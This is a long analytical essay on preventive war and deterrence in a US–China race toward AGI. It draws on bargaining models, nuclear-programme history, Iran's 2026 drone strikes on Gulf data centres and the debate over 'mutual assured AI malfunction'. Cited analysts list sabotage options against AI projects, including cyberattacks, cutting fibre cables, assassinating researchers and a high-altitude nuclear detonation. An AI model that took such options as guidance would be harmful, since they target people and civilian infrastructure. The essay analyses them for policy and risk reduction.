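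The finding in the paper's title is much weaker than the title suggests. It came from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. If both players had chosen safety in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The p-value for this result was just below the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance in one version of the analysis (0.048) and above it in two others (0.113 and 0.064).

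The pattern also depended on the players' last choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and their opponent had chosen safe development, the estimates suggest that a larger lead went with slightly more risk-taking instead. In a simpler analysis that ignored these differences, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafe development, possibly because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

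There is better evidence that people copied their opponents. In the main analysis, a player who had just chosen safety had almost twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. This result was also exploratory, and it fell just short of significance in the type of analysis that the researchers had planned (p = 0.057).

Even a firm result about falling behind would be hard to apply to states. The losing player could take risks without penalty, while a state that causes an AI disaster may suffer from it whether or not it wins. The players were also competing for £2, and they started level, so they had no established lead to protect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with AI language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did.

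### Who becomes reckless as the gap closes?

If the American lead over China shrank from eight months to four, Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict less caution in the United States. The mere possibility of China acting recklessly would be enough to cause this. Stafford and colleagues would expect the danger to start with China, because a smaller gap could make a gamble worthwhile. The United States might then rush to finish before China caused a disaster.

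The two models also differ on what would happen if China caught up completely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader has no room for safety when its lead is zero. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two bitter rivals may be safer when they are level, because each can still hope to win later with a technology it understands and so has less reason to use a dangerous one now. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no later round, so neither side has that reason to wait.

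Which model fits better depends partly on how the race ends. If the first state to reach AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage within weeks, neither side could wait without risking defeat, and the race would look more like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If states had years to improve their systems before anyone could win, Stafford and colleagues' model would be more realistic.

Officials' statements fit Armstrong and colleagues' account of the leader better than Stafford and colleagues' account of the laggard. Sacks treated a narrow American lead as a reason to hurry, while China's public plans don't treat an American AGI as a disaster that would justify a desperate gamble. But these statements were made during a political contest, and Chinese leaders might feel differently if they thought the United States was about to win.

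How a laggard catches up also matters. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that gains capability also learns to use it more safely. A company that catches up through distillation or theft may gain the capability without learning how its rival tested the system or kept it under control. Copying could therefore make a harmless laggard capable enough to gamble, without giving it a safer alternative.

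Sharing safety methods with the laggard might provide that alternative, but a small improvement in safety could also lead a cautious laggard to deploy a system it would otherwise hold back. Reducing enmity doesn't carry this risk in either model. If states mind less about a rival winning, the leader can take more precautions and the laggard has less reason to gamble, whatever the size of the lead.

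## When would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A laggard that fears losing the race can gamble on an unsafe system of its own or try to stop the leader by force. A leader may also be tempted to attack if a laggard is about to catch up. Either attack would be preventive, because the attacker would be acting on how it expected the balance of power to shift.

Many political scientists think fear of decline can lead to war because a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep a bargain once it has more power. Without that problem, two governments that both see the balance shifting should be able to agree on something that suits them both better than fighting, because war is so destructive.

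### Why a deal can fail

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and the stronger would win a war with probability 0.7. Each would also lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won, so the stronger state expects 0.6 from war and the weaker expects 0.2. Both would do better under any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8. If they agree about the odds, they should be able to reach such a settlement.

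Now suppose the quarrel lasts two periods, the prize is worth 1 in each, and one state is in decline. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will fall to p₂ in the second period. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by k.

If it fights now, it expects

2p₁ − k

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. By the second period the rival is stronger, and it will give the declining state just enough to make war not worth starting, which is p₂ − k. Peace is therefore worth at most

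1 + (p₂ − k)

The cost of war appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the declining state attacks if p₂ is less than 2p₁ − 1. With p₁ at 0.7, that threshold is 0.4. If p₂ will fall to 0.3, war is worth 1.4 − k and peace at most 1.3 − k, so the state attacks. If p₂ will fall only to 0.5, peace can be worth 1.5 − k, so the state doesn't attack.

To avoid a war today, the rival would willingly promise more than 0.3 − k in the second period. But it would have no reason to keep that promise then, and the declining state knows this. This commitment problem can arise even if both governments understand the situation perfectly.

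Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different explanations of war. When a state declines slowly, its rival can make a concession at each step, but there is a limit to what the rival can concede before a sudden decline. An intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case. A lead that grew by a month each year would be much easier to bargain over.

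The cost of war, k, cancels out only while it is smaller than p₂. If k is larger, the declining state would rather accept nothing in the second period than fight, so peace can be worth 1. With p₂ at 0.3, the state then attacks only if k is below 0.4. A high enough k therefore deters even a state that faces a steep decline.

### Two doubts that can prevent a war

The example assumes the declining state is certain that its chance of winning, p, will fall from 0.7 to 0.3. In reality it may have doubts. Any chance that p stays at 0.7 makes waiting more attractive, and the state attacks only if it is more than 75% sure that p will fall.

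The state may also doubt that an attack would work. Suppose a failed attack settles only the first period, after which the rival becomes stronger anyway. With k at 0.1, the state then attacks only if it thinks the attack has more than an 80% chance of stopping the shift. The table shows how the two doubts combine.

| Chance that the shift is coming | Chance that an attack would stop it | Value of attacking | Most that peace can be worth | Does the state attack? |
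|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.30 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 85% | 100% | 1.30 | 1.26 | Yes |
| 100% | 85% | 1.23 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 85% | 85% | 1.24 | 1.26 | No |

A state that is 85% sure of both things keeps the peace, although it would attack if it had only one of these doubts.

Both doubts should be large for AI. No government knows which training run, if any, will produce AGI, or how soon AGI would turn into military power. A government also couldn't be confident that bombing would stop a rival, since a company can copy a trained model to another data centre and the researchers would still know how they built it. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks crippling America's AI industry would take far more than a few small strikes.

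These numbers are for a war, and a state might lose very little by mounting a covert operation. Mueller points out that if a state would lose little enough by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even when success is unlikely. This is one reason some strategists expect sabotage to become a standing deterrent.

### Is the leader or the laggard more likely to attack?

In the two-period example, a state with no better than an even chance of winning today never attacks, however much weaker it expects to become. Its expected payoff from war is at most 1 over the two periods, before subtracting the cost of fighting, and a generous peace deal could give it that much. The state with the strongest motive to attack is powerful now but expects to be weak soon, like a leader about to lose its lead.

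A lasting prize changes this. If the second period is worth nine times as much as the first, a state with a 40% chance of winning now expects 4 − k from war. If its chance will fall to 20% by the second period, peace is worth at most 2.8 − k, so it attacks despite its poor odds. A laggard might reason this way if it believed the winner of the AI race would dominate forever.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare these motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, set out the variables that make preventive war more or less attractive, and work through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to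 prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

The two-period example suggests some reasons this might be true. A state that already had AGI could use it to plan the attack and to defend itself against retaliation, which would raise p₁. It would also know from its own system what the rival was about to gain, so it would have less doubt that a shift was coming. A laggard would have to guess how much the leader's AI could do, and it would be attacking a state that might already be much stronger.

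The laggard may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy what it could, and count on using the technology better. Spying would then serve China better than bombing, because destroying American laboratories would also destroy the research it hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

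If Burdette and Demelash are right, a shrinking lead is dangerous partly because of what the leader might do. Power transition theory, which is about what happens when a rising state overtakes a dominant one, usually focuses more on the challenger.

### Would AGI end nuclear deterrence?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them would be enormously destructive. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI could not remove that danger for either side. If it could, the case for a preventive attack would be much stronger.

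Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined great power. He infers that an economic boom driven by AGI would not enable a state to conquer a nuclear power.

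A state could not rehearse a strike on all of its enemy's weapons, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Even a perfect missile shield would leave a state vulnerable, because an enemy could smuggle small bombs into its cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

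Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. In a nuclear crisis, then, the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker. But he does not claim that nuclear weapons prevent all fighting, and AGI could help a state take territory that its opponent would not risk its cities to defend. Fearon mentions better targeting of American forces at the start of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A government could therefore have good reason to fear a rival's AGI even if it does not fear being conquered.

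Countermeasures also take time to build. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensors advance ten times as fast, so that a century of progress takes a decade. Before the US Navy first deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, sensors would be fifty years ahead of what the designers would have expected by the time the submarines retired.

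This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows where Fearon's case is weakest. The countermeasures he describes probably exist, but a government might not be able to put them in place fast enough. Fearon accepts that a hurried effort to restore a deterrent could be dangerous. Even then, he thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

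### What if leaders believe it anyway?

Even if Fearon is right about what AGI could do, a government that disagrees with him may attack. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a desperate state that started a disastrous war. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was far larger than theirs, but the United States had cut off their oil, and they expected their position to worsen each month they waited. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly if they were about to lose the race to AGI for good.

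Beliefs about AGI seemed to affect the advice people gave in RAND exercises where they had to tell the US government how to respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a special advantage recommended a more aggressive response, with plans that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is only modest support for Mueller's argument, because participants in an exercise don't have to live with the results of their advice.

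Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found them deeply uncertain about what AI would be able to do. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. A government that hears both could change its mind suddenly after one impressive demonstration, and would then have little time between taking the danger seriously and deciding whether to attack.

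Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. If leaders are most likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, then explaining powerful AI to them could make war more likely. Keeping them ignorant seems worse, because leaders who learned late about a rival's progress would have the least time to consider alternatives to force.

Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI would do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has limited control over this. Companies that need investors have good reasons to make large claims, which Chinese officials can also read.

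### What happened with nuclear programmes?

Governments have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought that country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests.

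All of these conditions apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea. But many of the best-known attacks on nuclear programmes happened during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German programme, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Once a war is under way, a state already faces much of the harm that starting one would bring. The famous exceptions are Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 and its destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

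The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and left a detailed record, which William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would threaten the rest of Asia. In July 1963 he asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would join or accept action against the Chinese programme. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested.

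In April 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that an attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The officials had both of the doubts in the example, and the first proved correct. China did not use its bomb to dominate Asia, and in 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations. If the United States had acted on Kennedy's fears, it might have started a war to prevent a decline that did not happen.

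States that attacked a rival's nuclear programme often faced the same problem again. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the Israeli raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme with more determination than before. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and eight months later they were at war with Iran again.

AI would be a different kind of target from a nuclear programme, which depends on a few specialised plants that a state can't quickly replace. Like those plants, the data centres that train frontier models are large and easy to see from space, but there are many of them, and companies use them for many other purposes. Destroying a chip factory might do more lasting damage than destroying a data centre, though it would take longer to affect a rival that had stockpiled chips.

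The nuclear record is also a poor guide because the countries in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China could. Still, nuclear weapons do not deter every attack on their owner's soil. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck its airfields, and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state planning a limited strike on a data centre might conclude that it too would avoid nuclear retaliation.

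### An American think tank plans for a Chinese AGI

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, the former White House official Jacob Stokes openly discusses such a strike. He divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A state would probably be most tempted to attack in the middle two phases. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single moment that outsiders can see.

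He recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his ranking of the military options. In his view, cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while missiles and bombs would be "the final option" and would carry the greatest risk of escalation.

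Stokes recommends studying the option of an attack in advance, and he also wants diplomatic channels with Beijing that cover AGI, though TechRadar's headline makes his report sound like a call to bomb China. He assumes AGI for the sake of analysis and makes no judgement about whether it will come, although TechRadar writes that he treats it as inevitable. He also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail.

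The case for a strike is weaker if AGI might not shift the balance of power, because the United States would be risking nuclear war over an uncertain decline. An exercise could be useful if it made officials say how sure they would need to be before ordering a strike. But Stokes also proposes tracking China's progress more closely, and better intelligence could remove the doubts that would otherwise keep a president from attacking.

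The Chinese reaction shows how planning of this kind can feed the security dilemma. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the think tank's ties to officials in Washington and warned that its ideas could become policy. Stokes does not speak for the US government, but a Chinese planner would take a risk by ignoring him.

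### Iran's strikes on data centres

By the time Stokes's report appeared, Iran had already attacked data centres from the air. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates the next day. The strikes started fires and cut off power, and the firefighting caused more damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged, possibly by a drone that landed nearby.

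Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, describes Iran's attack as the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. The Intercept (2026) raises the question of whether technology companies' work for armed forces makes their servers legitimate targets. The same building may store a bank's records and a military's files, so an attacker can claim a military purpose while doing most of its damage to civilians.

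The strikes did moderate physical damage but disrupted services from banking to shopping, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data. Iranian threats then extended to AI. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that Iranian state media published a list of "enemy" sites. According to The Washington Times (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly threatened to hit Stargate, a large AI data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

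Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf were retaliation in a war that had already begun, not a preventive attack on an AI programme. The damage to cloud services there did not stop anyone from training a frontier model. Iran's threat against Stargate was conditional and was meant to deter attacks on its power stations. The strikes do show that a state can hit a data centre with fairly cheap drones, and that at least one government is willing to do so.

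They also suggest that location matters. An attack on an American company's building in the Emirates is less likely to provoke an American nuclear response than an attack on Virginia or Texas. American companies that build large AI sites abroad may therefore be giving rivals targets that are easier to hit and less dangerous to attack. China could face the same problem with the chips its companies rent abroad.

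AI sites could also become targets in a war unrelated to the AI race. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or put pressure on its government. On the evidence so far, data centres seem more likely to be attacked during such a war than in a sudden peacetime strike.

### Three ways to make an attack less likely

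Mueller divides the possible defences into those that make an attack less likely to succeed, those that increase the attacker's losses, and those that make peace more attractive to the attacker.

He calls reducing an attack's chance of success "protect and preempt". A government can shoot down missiles, hide important sites, harden buildings and software, and spread work across several places so that no single loss is fatal. The defender pays for most of this whether or not anyone attacks, and security measures may slow its own research. Partial protection may achieve little if an attacker can choose a weaker target. The approach can also include destroying a rival's weapons before it uses them, which risks starting the war the defender wants to avoid.

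The second approach, "threaten and respond", relies on retaliation. It may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for forces meant to deter China. But a threat to destroy the attacker's data centres in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI industry in order to destroy the leader's. The defender would then have to threaten something worse, and its rival might not believe it would carry out the threat.

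Threats of retaliation are least likely to deter small or secret attacks. A president is unlikely to risk nuclear war over one burned-out data centre, and can't punish anyone for a corrupted training run if nobody knows who corrupted it. A clear red line can make a threat more believable, but a rival then also knows how far it can safely go.

In the third approach, "reassure and reward", the leader tries to persuade its rival that the future will be bearable without an attack. It could share some technology, open its work to outside scrutiny or even leave its AI sites vulnerable to attack, so that the rival could punish it for misusing AGI. This approach addresses the commitment problem most directly, because the laggard fears how the leader will behave once it is stronger. But the leader can later withdraw its rewards, so Mueller favours benefits that last only while both sides behave well,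 under agreements that neither side would gain much by breaking.

These approaches can conflict. Protecting a data centre makes it harder to destroy, which makes it less reassuring to a rival, and sharing technology with a nervous rival may calm it but also leave it better armed. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in tools that trace secret attacks to their source, since they make retaliation more credible without threatening a state that hasn't attacked. Most ways of making AI sites more resilient don't threaten anyone either, though companies may resist the expense.

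In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy based on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whichever country reaches AGI first. If the strategy worked, a rival would have less to gain by attacking American AI, and Washington would have less reason to attack first out of fear of a Chinese breakthrough. It would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough.

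## Can the threat of sabotage keep the race stable?

Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI harder to attack, but a better-known proposal works only while AI remains vulnerable. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by being ready to sabotage any attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

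### How MAIM is meant to work

Other states would have reason to fear a superintelligence whether or not its owner could control it, and they probably have the means to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. They also note that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project has less reason to start it.

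Attackers would start with covert sabotage and escalate to missile strikes only if milder measures failed. Starting small gives the target a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) adds more extreme options. China might secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to take the most violent steps.

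Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, whether or not any government has adopted it, and they also recommend it as a policy. Delaney separates the description from the recommendation, because someone could expect China to sabotage an American project and still think the world would be better off if it didn't.

If the first claim is right, it is odd that nobody has seen more sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this problem and finds little beyond export controls that would count as sabotage. Successful sabotage might stay secret, or governments might not yet think anyone is close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the claim hard to test.

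To make this situation less dangerous, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. They also want states to let rivals check what their AI projects are doing, and to avoid protecting those projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. Basic forms of MAIM would need no treaty. The aim is to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable.

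### How does it compare with nuclear deterrence?

The name invites a comparison with MAD, but the two schemes differ on almost every point that matters.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What does a state threaten?** | To destroy its enemy after a nuclear attack | To disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds |
| **Can it see the forbidden act?** | Usually: satellites and radar detect missile launches | Only partly: data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
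| **Is the red line clear?** | Yes, for a large nuclear attack | No; fully automated AI research is the main candidate |
| **Does the threat survive a first strike?** | Yes, if enough submarines or mobile launchers survive | Perhaps not, if the first state to succeed can block sabotage |
| **Does the attack work for good?** | It does damage that a country may never repair | It probably causes a delay |

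Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas under MAIM each side stays ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first rather than on retaliation, and say they compared it with MAD only to help explain it. They see one advantage in this, because retaliation requires a state to know who attacked it, whereas the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

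Their preferred comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That example gives little reason to expect stability, since bombing Iran's nuclear sites did not prevent another war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states should threaten sabotage if a rival starts an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. This is the fully automated form of the feedback loop that drives an intelligence explosion.

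*Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weak on all three that concern the red line. These require that nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, that rivals can monitor the line, and that they can explain it clearly.

A state could reach full automation of AI research by small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The share of research done by AI coding agents could keep growing without any obvious jump. A company that trains a better general programming model also gets a better AI researcher, even if it wasn't trying to build one. Even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from what its spies could learn.

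Once automated research is clearly under way, there might be little time left to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that window proves too short, they would set an earlier red line and use inspections to enforce it.

The MIRI essay argues that relying on inspections is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail, and the state would have to examine the resulting disclosures with great suspicion.

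Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia is probably more careful with its aircraft and drones because it does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down.

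These examples show that a threat can work without naming an exact threshold, but they involve events that are easy to detect. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and radar can follow an aircraft. With AI, the two governments might disagree about what had happened as well as whether it justified an attack. A state can't avoid provoking its rival if it doesn't know what the rival thinks it has seen.

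The MIRI essay would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments can count factories and large buildings more easily than they can measure a model's research ability. But such a rule would also hold back useful AI, and would no longer deter only the most dangerous projects.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

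Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published the same month. By Mazarr's account, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence of fragile supply chains and poor security partly supports the idea that the threat of sabotage can keep the race stable. A saboteur can ruin one training run without destroying a whole industry. But the MIRI essay points out that a developer can restart a damaged run from an earlier saved copy.

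Even the famously successful Stuxnet, a computer worm that physically damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment machines, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to disable this way, because different organisations run different kinds of equipment and can switch it off when they notice an attack. The MIRI essay also draws on two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret but kept developing AI, only more slowly. These exercises can't establish what governments would do, but they illustrate how sabotage could become routine without ending a race.

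A delay matters most when the race is close. Delaney counts sabotage as significant if it sets American AI back by at least six months, which is about as long as the American lead. So even if an attack left American companies free to rebuild, China could catch up, provided its own progress did not depend on copying them.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues argue that a state has little reason to give up a project for fear that a rival will sabotage it. Stopping also means losing the project, so a state that continues and is sabotaged is hardly worse off than one that stops.

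A small calculation shows how strong the threat would have to be. Let V be what a state would gain by succeeding instead of stopping, and L what it would lose by being sabotaged instead of stopping, including wasted money and any further punishment. If sabotage has a chance q of ending the project for good, the threat deters only when

q > V/(V + L)

If L is zero, as Rehman and colleagues roughly suggest, sabotage must be certain to succeed. If V is 10 and L is 2, it must have more than an 83% chance of success. Raising L to 10 lowers the threshold to 50%, but the attacker would have to threaten things other than the AI project. The MIRI essay similarly argues that sabotage alone would probably only delay a rival, so the threat might need to include wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

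If Fearon is right that AGI would give a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival, V is smaller and deterrence is easier. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he also infers that governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. MAIM may therefore work best in cases where it is least needed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't end the race. Suppose a fully automated project is worth 10 and a slower one, with people in charge, is worth 6. Without sabotage, a state would choose automation. If it expects a 60% chance of losing the automated project and a 20% chance of losing the slower one, with L at 2 for both, automation is worth 2.8 and the slower method 4.4, so the state still races, but more safely. It might also have to spend money on defence that it would otherwise spend on research, and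 if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

That only works if saboteurs can tell the two methods apart. If they attack whatever looks advanced, the slower method loses its advantage.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic about deterrence of any kind. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that AI is unsafe but fear the other's victory more, so each has a reason to release an unfinished system first. That reason exists only if leaders think defeat is worse than a high risk of disaster. If they do, the threat of sabotage could add to the danger, because a developer that expects to be attacked when it is close to finishing has another reason to finish early.

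Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Together these give a probability of about 25%. The figures are personal judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

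One of Delaney's doubts about the first step is that China might not see the danger in time. More influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, and China could miss the danger if they are wrong. At the last step, American leaders might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff or think it weak to give in. But Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would be willing to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to stop.

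A two-country analysis may leave out the most likely saboteur. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to attack American AI, because Russia has little chance of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer outright war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's models.

### Does MAIM create the danger it describes?

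Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government studies the other's research with growing paranoia. An intelligence mistake could then start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these objections are about the race to superintelligence itself. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' computers. Bad information and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous even without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state threatening sabotage is defending itself against an aggressor that seeks total dominance, but Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive".

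Silence about sabotage would not prevent it, but adopting MAIM as a policy could increase the danger because each state would need to keep its attacks ready to use. If Chinese hackers had secret access to the power supply of an American data centre, Washington could not know whether the hackers meant to stop a superintelligence or help an invasion of Taiwan. A public commitment to attack would also make it harder for a leader to do nothing when the evidence is doubtful.

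### Could states manage without the threat?

Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, and discoveries take years to test and turn into products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could gain complete dominance or another would have a good reason to attack. He also sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders currently expect such a moment.

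Under his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare the country for accidents and attacks involving AI. It would also hide, spread out and protect its AI sites, and keep the ability to retaliate against an attack on them.

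Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for the promises to be enough by themselves. Parts of the plan also conflict, since a state that hides its data centres gives its rival less evidence that it is keeping its word. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic, whereas Mazarr thinks protection would ease tensions by making a surprise attack pointless.

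Mazarr's view makes more sense if China mainly fears an attack on its own AI than if it fears an American superintelligence and wants to be able to stop it.

Frelinger and Mueller rely less on a forecast. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open however AI develops. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond, so its commanders don't have to fire at the first warning. AGI Rideout applies this idea to the AI industry, arguing that a country that could survive an attack or a rival's breakthrough would have less need to act on uncertain intelligence.

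The strategy still requires a government to notice new AI-enabled weapons in time to counter them. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, calls this inconsistent, because the difficulty of monitoring AI is also one of the main objections to MAIM. But new hardware, such as a drone or submarine sensor, is easier to monitor than AI development because a state usually has to build and test it where others may see it. This does not apply to cyberweapons. The review also warns that riding out the transition could merely postpone defeat if AI improved itself too fast for any countermeasure, which is the case MAIM is designed for. Resilience is the better choice if a country would have time to recover from falling behind.

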